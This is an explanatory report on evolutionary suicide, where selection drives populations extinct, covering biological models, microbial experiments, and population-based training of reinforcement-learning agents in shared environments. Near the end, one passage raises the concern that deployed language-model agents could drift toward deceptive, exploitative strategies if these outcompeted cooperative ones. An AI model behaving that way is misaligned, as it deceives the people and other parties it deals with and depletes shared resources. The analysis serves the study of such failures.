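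In an example from Boldin and Kisdi, the trigger is unrelated to the evolving trait. When the hosts' natural death rate is low, at 0.01, mild strains of their pathogen evolve to a virulence of about 0.84 and stop there. If food shortage or heat raises that rate to 0.8, the same strains evolve to be too virulent for the hosts to survive. Dieckmann and Ferrière also report a fishing model in which a constant yearly catch selects for fish that mature younger and smaller, and this adaptation can wipe out the stock.

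### What prevents extinction in the models

Models easily produce selection gradients that lead to extinction, which raises the question of why so many species persist. Parvinen and Dieckmann think evolutionary suicide could be fairly common, since most species that ever lived are extinct and the cause is rarely clear from fossils. They also name several natural safeguards against it.

If a trait harms its carrier, that harm protects the population only if it rises steeply enough before the trait reaches the extinction boundary. In the body-size example, the loss of births stopped body size from increasing when c = 1 but not when c = 3. In the feeding model, cannibalism protects the predator in a similar way. Adults that eat young of their own species still benefit from hunting when there are no consumers, so they keep the hunting ability that excludes competitors.

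Spatial structure helps a population survive when the damage individuals cause stays near them. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil* (Abs, Leman and Ferrière, 2020) simulated soil microbes whose enzymes release food that neighbours can also use. In a single well-mixed site with about ten cells, the microbes started by putting half the food they absorbed into enzymes. In most of ten runs, this share declined until the population died out. On a grid of 100 such sites, stable enzyme production could evolve. This depended on local populations dying out, cells moving into the vacated sites, and food spreading slowly between sites.

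Space does not guarantee protection, since the animals in the patch model had plenty of it. Abs and colleagues point out that cheats which make no enzymes may starve in their own neighbourhood, whereas cheats which make slightly less than other cells do themselves little harm. A community can therefore resist cells that make no enzymes and still lose its enzymes to a long succession of cells that each make a little less.

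In a small local population, an individual's neighbours are often its relatives, so its restraint or generosity benefits others who carry the same genes. This requires offspring to stay near their parents. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model of altruism in which individuals move around a lot and survive only because they help one another. Types that help slightly less still receive almost as much help, and they spread until the population can no longer sustain itself.

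Coevolution can remove the danger of extinction by changing a trait's effects. Males that harass females may gain matings but reduce the number of young the females produce, so selection for more harassment can drive the population extinct. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a model in which females evolve resistance at the same time and the population survives.

Evolving behaviour can also reduce the chaotic fluctuations that can drive a population extinct. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that search for breeding sites and can reject crowded ones. If animals can breed only when alone on a site, those that settle anywhere waste many sites by sharing them, and the population can fluctuate chaotically. Selection favours accepting only empty sites, and the population size then becomes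 steady. Yet in some versions of the model, the evolution of site choice led to extinction.

Genetic variety mostly just delays extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated a sexual population in which ten genes determined body size. With only two variants of each gene, individuals differed widely in size, and the population lingered at the extinction boundary before it died out. The largest animals left few or no young, which reduced competition for the smaller ones and slowed the increase in average size for a while. With many variants of each gene, individuals differed less, and the population went extinct much as an asexual one would.

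Chance protects a population only in special circumstances. In the soil model, random local extinctions free up space, which helps keep enzyme production going across the grid. For a single small population, chance is usually a threat. Some models end in a collapse to a low but stable density instead of zero, and random fluctuations can then wipe out the survivors. In one version of the feeding model, evolution stops just short of the boundary, where any disturbance or unusually large mutation can push the predators past it. Real populations can therefore die out under conditions where the equations predict survival.

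| Model and condition | How viability is lost | Where selection leads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size, small gain in contests (c = 1) | sudden drop at s = 2 | stops at 1.76 | survives |
| Body size, large gain in contests (c = 3) | sudden drop at s = 2 | across the boundary | extinction |
| Numbers shrink smoothly, mutant fitness defined at zero | smooth decline | away from the boundary | survives |
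| Disease with a fixed number of contacts per host | smooth decline | virulence rises past 1.18 | hosts and pathogen die out |
| Consumers without deaths from crowding | cycles become too wide | harvest intensity rises past 0.2238 | consumers and resource die out |
| Modified Ricker model | chaotic crashes become too deep | growth trait rises past 19.63 | extinction |
| Predator that excludes its competitor, no cannibalism | competitor invades | hunting ability disappears | predator dies out |
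| Predator that must match its prey's size | food intake becomes too low | prey evolves away | predator dies out, prey survives |
| Patches, 5% of migrants die | sudden drop if dispersal is too low | intermediate dispersal | survives |
| Patches, 12% of migrants die | sudden drop if dispersal is too low | dispersal keeps falling | extinction |
| Soil microbes in one mixed site | too little food released | enzyme production falls | extinction in most runs |
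| Soil microbes on a grid, slow spread of food | too little food released | stable enzyme production | survives |

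## Has selection been seen to destroy living populations?

Researchers have watched selection destroy populations of bacteria in the laboratory. They have found possible examples in wild species, but have not traced the whole chain from a favoured trait to an extinction in any of them.

A convincing case must show that a harmful trait spread because its carriers outreproduced their neighbours, that its spread caused the extinction, and that the population would have survived without it. Microbes are well suited to testing this because an experimenter can grow the same population with and without the trait and count the cells in both.

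### Bacteria that cheat at making spores

The clearest case is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When the cells starve, tens of thousands of them cooperate to form a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority turn into spores, tough cells that can survive until food returns. The others die or stay as ordinary cells. Some mutants, called cheaters, form few or no spores by themselves but more than their share when they develop among normal cells. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, worked with two cheater strains from populations that had grown for 1,000 generations in a nutrient-rich liquid, where cells didn't need spores and losing the ability to make them did no harm.

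Schaal and colleagues measure a cheater's advantage as

W = log₁₀(spores per cheater cell) − log₁₀(spores per normal cell)

where the cells are those present when starvation begins. A positive W means that cheaters gain ground. At W = 0.7, a cheater cell leaves five times as many spores as a normal one.

Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, tested what happens when this advantage operates repeatedly. They mixed normal cells with one of several cheater strains, starved each mixture until spores formed, and then let the spores germinate and multiply in fresh food. They repeated this cycle several times, counting both types after every starvation and every regrowth. The mixtures had four outcomes. In some, cheaters persisted at a high frequency with little effect on total numbers. In others, they persisted after total numbers had crashed. Sometimes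 the cheaters died out and the normal cells survived, and sometimes the whole population died out.

An example with invented numbers shows how a population can get that far. Suppose one cell in a hundred is a cheater and W stays at 0.7. Cheaters make up 4.8% of the spores after one round of starvation, then 20%, 56%, 86% and 97% after each of the next four rounds. If fruiting bodies fail to form when fewer than one cell in ten is normal, the sixth round produces no spores.

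W can change in real mixtures, which probably explains why some populations survived. As normal cells become scarce, cheaters have fewer to exploit and so produce fewer spores themselves. If W reaches zero while the group still makes plenty of spores, both types can persist. If W turns negative, the cheaters can vanish before the last normal cells do. The whole population dies if spore production fails before either happens.

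The extinctions meet all three conditions. Cheaters spread because they left more spores, their spread ruined the fruiting bodies, and normal cells survive starvation well when no cheaters are present. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues explain the deaths in the same way in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*. The main reservation is that the experimenters added the cheaters to the mixtures themselves, and each cheater differed from normal cells by a large step, unlike the small mutations of adaptive dynamics. The experiments don't show how often such mutants arise and meet normal cells in soil.

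Evolution can also repair the damage. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* describes a later experiment by Velicer's group in which most mixtures of cheaters and cooperators died out. One recovered because a cheater acquired a single mutation. Its descendants, which the researchers named Phoenix, cooperated again and left more survivors than either original strain. Normal cells can also evolve defences. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, long exploitation by one type of cheater led to a cooperating strain that suppresses it, probably with a chemical inhibitor.

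Cheaters may have fewer opportunities in soil than in a laboratory. Schaal and colleagues fed cheater and normal strains rich or poor food for four days, then mixed them at a ratio of one cheater cell to nine normal cells and starved them. The cheaters' advantage generally shrank or disappeared if either strain had grown on poor food. Cheaters may also succeed only against close relatives of their parent strain, since *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* found that cooperators with a separate evolutionary history can resist them.

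Wild strains can destroy one another even without cheaters. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) collected nine strains from distant places and starved them in all 36 possible pairs. Every strain made spores well alone, but in most pairs each strain harmed the other, and a few whole populations died out. These deaths meet the third condition but not the first, because the strains were already hostile when they were paired and the researchers did not follow the hostility as it evolved.

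### Yeast that survives until conditions worsen

Yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down table sugar outside the cell, so cells that don't make the enzyme can live off their neighbours, as in the model of soil microbes. The biologists Sanchez and Gore mixed producers and non-producers and followed hundreds of populations for 50 to 100 generations. Non-producers spread when producers were common, but large mixed populations did not collapse. They settled at a stable mixture that could contain nine non-producers for every producer.

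The harm appeared when the researchers suddenly diluted the cultures much more heavily. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* reports that all the pure producer populations survived this fast change, but only one of six mixed populations did. Selection had made the mixed populations fragile by favouring non-producers, but it did not drive them extinct without the outside shock. Six populations is also a small sample for estimating a survival rate.

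Small mixed populations collapsed for a different reason. Selection was raising the share of producers, but too slowly to save them. A collapse during evolution therefore does not prove that evolution caused it.

### Bacteria that make their own medium lethal

The soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* can kill off its own population in a day by turning sugar into acids. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew it in a medium with 1% glucose and varying amounts of phosphate, a buffer that resists changes in acidity. With 10 millimoles of phosphate per litre, the bacteria multiplied at first and lowered the pH from 7 to about 4, which they cannot tolerate. The researchers found no living cells after 24 hours. With 100 millimoles, the bacteria survived.

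At 26 millimoles, dense cultures died and sparse ones grew, the reverse of an Allee effect. Slowing the bacteria down with less sugar, or with a moderate dose of antibiotic, alcohol or salt, could save them.

More than one species destroys itself this way. Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 soil strains and tested 21 of those that changed the acidity most. Five died with little buffer and grew with more. Four grew more slowly with little buffer, eleven did about equally well either way, and one did better with little. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports that *Pseudomonas veronii* kills itself by making its medium too alkaline, and that buffer saves it too.

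The buffered cultures answer two of the three questions by showing that the change in acidity caused the deaths and that the populations would otherwise have lived. But no new trait spread. The cells that died belonged to the same strain as those that survived in buffer. Deer that strip an island of plants can likewise starve without any change in their genes. Ratzke and colleagues call this ecological suicide, to distinguish it from evolutionary suicide.

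They suspect that selection produced this self-destruction. A cell that uses sugar quickly keeps the benefit but shares the acid with all its neighbours, so ecological suicide might be the result of evolutionary suicide. A test would mix fast and slow acid producers and check whether the fast ones take over before the culture dies. Bacteria can inherit such differences. In several species of *Burkholderia*, normal cells detect crowding and switch to a metabolism that avoids self-destruction, while mutants that cannot detect it kill themselves. This does not show whether the mutants would outcompete normal cells in a mixture.

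One experiment comes closer to linking the two processes. *Parallels and promising directions* (Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir, 2018) cites work by the biologist Michael Travisano and colleagues in which bacterial populations crashed more often as they adapted to a stressful environment. This suggests that heritable change made the populations less stable, though a crash is not an extinction.

### Candidates in the wild

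Outside the laboratory, biologists look for traits that help individuals but are more common in lineages that die out. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2017) lists large body size in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. A large mammal may win more contests, but it needs more food and its species usually has fewer members. A plant that fertilises itself needs no partner, and an asexual female produces no males, so both can multiply quickly. But their descendants mix genes less, which may leave them less able to adapt when conditions change.

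None of these candidates clearly passes all three tests. For body size, even the first is in doubt. Jablonski describes a study of the two major groups of hoofed mammals in Europe and North America, in which the largest animals became larger over time although there was little overall growth within lineages. Differences in which species multiplied and which died out seem to explain more of the trend. If selfing and asexual species die out because they cannot keep up with a changing climate, selection has made them vulnerable, but they might have lasted indefinitely in a steady climate.

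Rankin and López-Sepulcre's group adds two comparisons across species. Extinction risk is higher among bird species with more intense competition between rival males' sperm, and among plants with large genomes, which tend to carry more DNA that copies itself without helping the plant. Both associations fit the theory, but neither shows that the conflict caused any particular extinction. The group also mentions the huge-antlered Irish elk as a possible example of what Haldane had in mind, but says the antlers' role in its extinction is far from certain.

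Many documented conflicts do not destroy anything. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) distinguishes a "collapsing" tragedy, which destroys the shared resource or the cooperation completely, from a "component" tragedy, which only reduces it. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than is best for the colony, but the colony survives. In the Cape honey bee, workers stop helping and lay their own eggs, and colonies do collapse, though other colonies can replace them. Male lizards that harass females reduce the population without eliminating it.

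Extinct species leave little evidence of whether selection destroyed them. Nobody can measure whether carriers of a trait had more young than their neighbours, or rerun the species' history without the trait. Fossils preserve antlers and limb bones, but seldom show how much food an animal left for others. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) notes that the usual explanation of an extinction is an environmental change to which the species could not adapt. The yeast experiment shows how that explanation could be incomplete. Pure cultures survived the heavier dilution, but anyone who saw only the last days of the mixed cultures would have blamed the dilution for their extinction.

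### How common is it?

A sceptic can argue that evolutionary suicide is largely an artefact of models, because theorists choose the equations and an unrealistic assumption, such as harvesting with no drawback in the consumer example, can make extinction look easy. In *Evolution by natural selection to extinction*, Parvinen (2016) examined how far the result depends on such choices by deriving a population model from harvesting, mate finding and egg production. A single multiplier in the model depends on both egg survival and harvesting effort, so a theorist who simply lets it evolve has not specified which trait is changing or what disadvantage it brings its carrier.

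Another reason for doubt is that harmful selection often stops by itself. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) analyses two types whose success depends on how common they are. In one version of the example, with invented values, type A has a fitness of 1 − 0.5p, where p is A's share of the population, and type B always has a fitness of 0.9. Average fitness peaks at 0.905 when A makes up 10% of the population. A continues to spread until it reaches 20%, which lowers average fitness to 0.900, and then selection stops.

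In a model that tracks population size, Svensson and Connallon also show that growth returns to zero once crowding takes effect, so the decline need not continue. Their calculation assumes that the population has not already died out, which is the point in dispute. They leave open whether such selection more often raises or lowers fitness in nature, but in their model of a changing environment it usually reduces the speed of change that a population can survive.

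The reply to the sceptics is that living populations are a biased sample. Those in which selfish traits could spread without limit have died out, and the survivors have some protection, such as the cannibalism that saved the predator in one model. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko therefore expect living organisms to resist at least the most common cheaters. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium* has one such defence. Some of its cells die to form a stalk that helps the others disperse as spores. Because of a gene called *dimA*, a mutant that avoids becoming stalk also loses the ability to form spores.

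Species need not destroy themselves for this filter to work. In the model by Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, animals put a share z of their effort into fighting members of their own species. The part of a mutant's fitness that depends on its fighting is

(z′/z)^α · (1 − cz′)

where α measures how well fighting pays and c its personal cost. Selection on individuals stops at z = α/(c(1 + α)), which is 0.09 when α = 0.1 and c = 1. A species that lives alone loses little by fighting this much. With a peaceful competitor present, it dies out before z even reaches that level. With α = 0.05, fighting stops at 0.048 and both species survive, but the fighters become much rarer.

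A simulation of many species produced the same filtering on a larger scale. The median α among the surviving species fell from 3.46 to 1.65 when each species lived in isolation, and to 0.63 when they competed. Biologists have long objected that selection among species is too weak and slow to matter, because species are replaced far less often than individuals. Jablonski accepts that it is generally too slow to build something as complex as a wing, but argues that it can still determine how many winged species there are.

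Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the biased-sample argument. Living species would also lack ruinous traits if selfishness had never been rewarded enough to cause many extinctions, so counting such traits among survivors cannot decide between the two explanations. They suggest studying regions where people have introduced new species and native ones suddenly face unfamiliar competitors. If extinctions there fall mainly on species with intense internal conflict, after allowing for how much the competitors' needs overlap, selfishness matters for survival. Extreme conflict should also be rarer where many species live together than where few do.

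## Which of these conditions does population-based training meet?

Standard population-based training (PBT) meets two of the six conditions under which selection destroyed the consumers in the earlier example. Copies inherit the differences between members, and selection acts on each member's own score. But the members usually train in separate environments, their number never changes, and every episode starts from a fresh environment. Whether a member can reach an irreversible state depends on the task.

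PBT can also train agents that share a world. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained 50 agents that met in random groups of five to collect apples in episodes of 1,000 steps. PBT copied the agents with the highest individual returns. In the game Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so a patch stripped of apples stays bare until the episode ends. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no reward.

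| Condition | Consumers in the model | Standard PBT | PBT in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that copies inherit | yes | yes | yes |
| Selection on individual success | yes, through offspring | yes, through ranking | yes, through ranking |
| Shared environment that members alter | yes | no | yes, in groups of five |
| State with no way back | yes, extinction | depends on the task | bare patches, within an episode |
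| Numbers that can fall | yes | no | no |
| Environment that never resets | yes | no | no, a reset every 1,000 steps |

When PBT meets a condition, it can do so more strongly than the consumers do. A copy inherits everything its source has learned, so a habit of heavy harvesting can pass intact from one agent to another. Jaderberg and colleagues count this among the method's strengths because it quickly spreads one agent's chance discovery to the rest.

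A ranking also doesn't reflect the size of an advantage. Near the fold, a slightly greedier consumer grew less than half as fast as it did at s = 3, but a ranking would put it first in both cases unless noise in the scores hid the difference. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a stricter selection rule, in which each member compares its scores from the last ten episodes with those of one other randomly chosen member, and copies that member only if the other's scores are higher by a statistically significant margin.

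### One shared resource or many separate ones

Parvinen and Dieckmann's consumer-resource model can show the effect of sharing, although they did not apply it to training. Suppose each policy has its own harvest intensity s, which PBT multiplies by 0.8 or 1.2 after copying. Each policy controls an equal share of the consumers, and its score is sN, the food that one of its consumers takes per unit of time. All policies start at s = 3.

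If all the policies feed on one resource, they all face the same resource density N. A policy with s = 3.6 therefore takes 20% more than a policy with s = 3, however little of the resource is left. The policy with s = 3.6 ranks higher, so others copy it and 3.6 becomes the common value. A second successful 20% increase raises s to 4.32, which is past the extinction boundary at 4.283. The average intensity crosses the boundary when about 95% of the policies have adopted the second increase. The resource then has no equilibrium left and dies out.

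If each policy instead has its own resource and its own consumers, all of which harvest with the same s, the damage a policy causes falls entirely on that policy, and the ranking changes.

| Harvest intensity s | Food per consumer, sharing with policies at s = 3 | Food per consumer, own environment | Total yield, own environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.61 | 1.88 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.577 |
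| 3.6 | 2.42 | 1.95 | 0.536 |
| 4.32 | 2.90 | 0 | 0 |

The policy with s = 4.32 ranks first when it shares a resource with restrained policies, but last when it has its own environment and must rely on what it leaves unconsumed. With separate environments, total yield peaks near s = 3.1, where the resource supports the most consumers, so selection keeps s near that value and there is no collapse. Food per consumer peaks at the same point, so separate environments prevent collapse whether the score is a total or an average.

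Groups of five, like those in Harvest, fall between these two cases, since each policy bears only part of the damage it does. If one policy with s = 3.6 joins four with s = 3, the resource settles at 0.648 instead of 0.672. The greedy policy takes 2.33, while policies in groups without a greedy member take 2.02. Selection also favors the next increase, since a policy at s = 4.32 takes 2.18, while policies in groups where everyone is at 3.6 take 1.95. In groups of two, the second increase narrowly fails, because the greedier policy takes 1.93, compared with 1.95 in groups where both are at 3.6. In this model, groups have to be very small to stop the escalation.

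Separate environments protect the resource only if scoring lasts long enough for the damage to show. A policy with s = 4.32 that takes over an environment in equilibrium at s = 3 gets 44% more food at first, then less, and finally none. A program that scored only the beginning would pick this policy, which destroys its own food supply.

The original PBT experiments used separate environments, so their success does not show that PBT is safe in shared ones. When Wang and colleagues selected agents on individual returns and left their rewards unchanged, total reward settled at zero in Cleanup and at about 400 in Harvest, which is what the group gets when everyone picks as fast as possible. This outcome is expected under shared scoring, but the agents were also learning from their own rewards between copies. Every condition used PBT, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of copying from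 the effect of learning.

### What a fixed number of members changes

A PBT population keeps a fixed number of members, so it can permanently lose only the resource or the reward. Some multi-agent systems let the number of agents vary, such as the one in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), where agents have genotypes and can be born and die.

Keeping the number of consumers fixed can bring the loss of the resource closer. In the consumer-resource model, the resource grows fastest per head at a density of 0.5, where births exceed natural deaths by exactly 1. Consumers remove s × C per head of the resource, where C is the consumers' density. If C stays at 0.286, its equilibrium value for s = 3, consumers take more than the resource can replace at any density once s passes 3.50. Raising s from 3 to 3.6 in a single step therefore destroys the resource.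 If consumers can starve, their density falls to 0.275 at s = 3.6, and the resource survives.

Ranking removes a related safeguard. The theorem that Gyllenberg and Parvinen extended rules out evolutionary suicide through a smooth decline, because types beyond a smooth boundary cannot grow even in an almost empty habitat. PBT does not require this ability to grow, since a member only needs to score higher than the others, however low all the scores are.

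For example, a resource without an Allee effect might grow at a rate of 1 − N per head while a fixed number of agents remove an average of s̄ per head. The resource settles at N = 1 − s̄, which falls smoothly to zero as s̄ rises to 1. The agents' sustained harvest is greatest at s̄ = 0.5. At s̄ = 0.9, the resource is at 0.1 and an agent of average intensity gets 0.09, but an agent with an intensity of 1.08 gets 0.108 and ranks first. If the other agents stay at 0.9, the average passes 1 once these more intensive agents make up more than 56% of the population, and the resource shrinks to zero. In the same equations, consumers that needed food to survive could not eliminate the resource, because their numbers would fall as it became scarce and it would recover.

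The theorem did not apply to the pathogens studied by Boldin and Kisdi for a similar reason. A faster-spreading strain kept its advantage however scarce hosts became, just as a higher-ranked agent in PBT keeps its advantage however scarce reward becomes.

Once every member scores zero, however, the scores can no longer be used to rank them. Under the 20% rule, copying can continue, but who copies whom is arbitrary. Under the significance test, no member copies another. If the resource is permanently gone, a restrained member also earns nothing, so neither selection nor learning from reward can lead the population back.

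Total reward can stay at zero even when the environment could recover. In Cleanup, the agents could bring the apples back at any time by clearing the waste, but the agent that cleans earns nothing for doing so, and others can eat the new apples. An observer would need to check the orchard as well as the scores to tell this trap from the permanent loss of a resource.

### How learning resembles selection

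Between one copy and the next, members of a PBT population change through reinforcement learning, and this too can resemble natural selection. Biologists describe how the shares of competing types change with the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i·(f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of type i, f_i is its fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below.

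Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that a simple learning rule follows the same equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the rule. An agent chooses an action with probability p and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. It then raises p by αu(1 − p), where α is a small step size, and lowers the probabilities of its other actions in proportion.

Suppose an agent harvests hard with probability 0.1 for a payoff of 0.6 and lightly with probability 0.9 for a payoff of 0.5. Its average payoff is 0.51. One step of learning raises the probability of harvesting hard by an average of α × 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.51), or 0.009α. In a population where 10% of the animals harvest hard, with the same payoffs as fitness, their share increases at a rate of 0.009 per unit of time under the replicator equation. As α shrinks towards zero, the agent's learning follows this equation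 exactly over any fixed stretch of time.

The competing types here are the actions available to one agent, and their shares are the probabilities with which it chooses them. PBT can therefore favour hard harvesting through both learning, which makes it more frequent within each agent, and copying, which spreads the agents that do it most. Exploration, which makes agents try actions that currently look worse, corresponds to mutation. Garrido-Merchán gives an equation for a version of Q-learning, a common learning method, that updates its estimates for all actions at once. The equation has a replicator term and a second term that pushes the probabilities towards equality.

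Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to raise expected reward, match replicator dynamics less exactly. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame show that the update to each of a simple policy's parameters has the form of the replicator equation. But the agent must still turn these parameters into probabilities, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the result only resembles replicator dynamics.

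The difference is greatest for rare actions. Suppose one of two actions pays 0.1 more than the other but has a probability of only 0.01. Its probability grows at a rate of 0.00099 under the replicator equation and about 0.00002 under ordinary gradient ascent, which is some 50 times slower. This ratio grows as the action becomes rarer. Under gradient ascent, a rare action may therefore hardly spread at all, even with an advantage that would make a rare mutant multiply exponentially. The natural gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities, does recover the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this relation in an update rule for neural networks.

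The equations describe a push towards whatever gives an individual a higher payoff, which need not end in collapse. Garrido-Merchán uses the hawk-dove game, in which animals contest a prize worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight and get −1 each on average, because an injury subtracts 4. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, with an average payoff of 0.5, half of what doves alone would get. Total reward is lower than it could be, but the prize is available again in every contest and there is no boundary for the population to cross.

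Most proofs of the link concern games of this kind. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) points out that actions in such games determine payoffs but do not change the environment. The proofs support the comparison between learning and selection, but they leave out how a resource responds, and collapse depends on that response. Researchers have since derived related equations for games whose state changes.

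### Where the likeness fails

Learners can take the future into account, unlike selection on present success. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out how much foresight is enough for cooperation in several games. In one, two players share an environment that is either productive or degraded. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b_A in the productive state but only b_B in the degraded one. The environment will be productive in the next round if both cooperate and degraded if either defects.

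A player who defects once saves c now. In the next round, that player receives b_B instead of b_A, a loss that counts for γ(b_A − b_B), where γ is the discount factor. Cooperation in both states is therefore stable if

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With a cost of 1 and benefits of 3 and 1.5, γ must exceed 0.67. A learner with γ = 0 never meets the condition.

Foresight helps less when many agents share the damage. Geng and colleagues also analysed a game in which k players can each contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by r_A in a productive state or r_B in a degraded one and divided equally. Each defector adds to the risk of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. When the future loss from degradation is large enough, cooperation is stable if k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so cooperation is stable in groups of up to four.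 Raising γ to 1 lifts the limit only to 4.5, so cooperation in a group of five is not stable even with complete patience. Each player still gives up its whole contribution but receives only a share of the benefit it preserves.

PBT could also undo foresight that its members have learned, because it combines learning from experience with imitation. The discount factor affects how a member trains, but PBT ranks members by the rewards they have received. In a shared environment, a patient policy that leaves food behind can rank below a greedier one and disappear. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, also contrast learning from experience, which can aim at long-term reward, with imitation, which copies whoever is doing well now.

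Some learners also predict how others will learn. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 agents that each accounted for their opponent's next learning step. These agents cooperated more than ordinary learners in the stag hunt, a game where two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but they were slower to reach cooperative outcomes in the hawk-dove game. Predicting others' learning therefore does not protect against selfish behaviour in every game.

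Unlike mutation, gradient learning has a direction. In adaptive dynamics, most mutants may be worse than the residents, and the population changes only when a better one appears and spreads. A learning agent estimates which change would raise its reward and makes that change. All the agents can do this at once, so a population can move towards a boundary without a rare type taking over. Diversity among the agents therefore does not guarantee safety if the same incentive acts on all of them.

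The analogy also fails when agents share weights. Developers often train one network to control every agent in the environment, so any change to it affects all the agents immediately, and no mutant competes with residents. Whether training accounts for damage to the group depends on the objective. If each update improves one agent's reward while treating the other agents' behaviour as fixed, the network can still learn selfish behaviour.

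Garrido-Merchán gives a traffic example. Each driver in a large fleet can take a road with a fixed penalty of 1 or a road whose penalty equals the fraction of the fleet that uses it. A policy that is best for each driver, given what the others do, sends everyone down the second road, and everyone gets a penalty of 1. A planner who minimised the fleet's total penalty would send half down each road, for an average of 0.75. One network could learn either solution. If a program ranks whole networks by their fleets' total reward, with each fleet in its own environment, it selects for the planner's solution.

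### Do resets and checkpoints make collapse harmless?

In ordinary training, the main loss from a collapse is computing time. The simulated orchard is full again at the next episode, and the developers can reload a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the decline. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds or minutes of operation.

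But neither resetting the resource nor restoring a checkpoint changes what selection favours. After a reset, the population still has the policies that destroyed the resource. Restoring a checkpoint replaces them with earlier policies, but the scoring that favoured the destructive ones stays the same. If developers return a population to s = 3 and let it share one resource again, the same two increases will raise s above 4.283.

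Agents can even learn to exhaust a resource if their environment resets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single agent can either pick one apple per step indefinitely or strip the orchard in 300 steps for a total of 400 apples. If the orchard resets every 300 steps, stripping it yields 400 apples per episode and careful picking yields only 300. If it resets every 1,000 steps, careful picking yields 1,000 apples and stripping still yields 400. An agent trained on the short episodes therefore learns to strip the orchard, which is the right policy only because the apples are regularly replaced. In an orchard that never resets, the same agent would get only 400 apples in total.

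Robotics research faces this problem because the physical world does not reset itself. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that removing resets has caused learning to fail on difficult tasks. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), a simulated robot can knock a puck out of reach and a simulated walker can jump off a cliff. Each then stays stuck until it requests an outside reset. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) notes that standard test suites do not vary how reversible their environments are, and adds a setting that adjusts how severe irreversible states are in eight robotic tasks. These studies concern agents that get stuck through their own actions, so they do not test whether selection would drive a population into such a state.

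Continuing deployment could meet the conditions that ordinary training does not. Agents working in the same market or fishery share an environment, and their operators can run more copies of those that earn most and shut down the rest. The number of agents can then rise and fall, and deployment is not divided into episodes. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) raises the related concern that deployed agents built on language models might drift towards exploitation, whatever their original objectives, if deceptive strategies kept outcompeting cooperative ones.

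The operators could still reload old weights, but this does not restore resources the agents have used up. A company whose agents solve separate puzzles can go back to last week's version and lose little, but if its agents have emptied a fishery, last week's version will have no fish to catch.

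## What is lost when all members of a training population become alike?

A population whose members become alike loses networks that would have done better later, as well as its protection against events that the shared behaviour cannot handle. Loss of diversity is the best-documented failure of population-based training (PBT) itself. It results from copying whichever members score best at the moment, so it can happen without a shared resource or any conflict between members.

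### Copying the leader too early

Selection on present scores can discard a network that is behind now but would have finished ahead. For example, a high learning rate helps a network find better solutions but stops it from settling on one. A lower rate lets the network settle, and its score usually jumps immediately. Good schedules therefore keep the rate high for much of training and lower it late.

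Suppose networks A and B are both 60% accurate. A lowers its learning rate, reaches 66% by the next comparison and would level off at 70%. B keeps its rate high, reaches 62% and would finish at 76% if it lowered the rate later. PBT compares 66 with 62 and overwrites B with a copy of A. Mutation can raise the copied rate again, but a member with a higher rate tends to score worse at the next comparison, so PBT overwrites it too.

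Dalibard and Jaderberg measured the damage in 2021 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They ran PBT with populations of 50 image classifiers, and PBT lowered the learning rate from early in training. They then trained new networks from scratch on the schedules PBT had found. These networks averaged 71.7% accuracy on test images, compared with 76.6% under a hand-tuned schedule. The hand-tuned schedule kept the rate high until the 30th pass through the data, then cut it tenfold three times.

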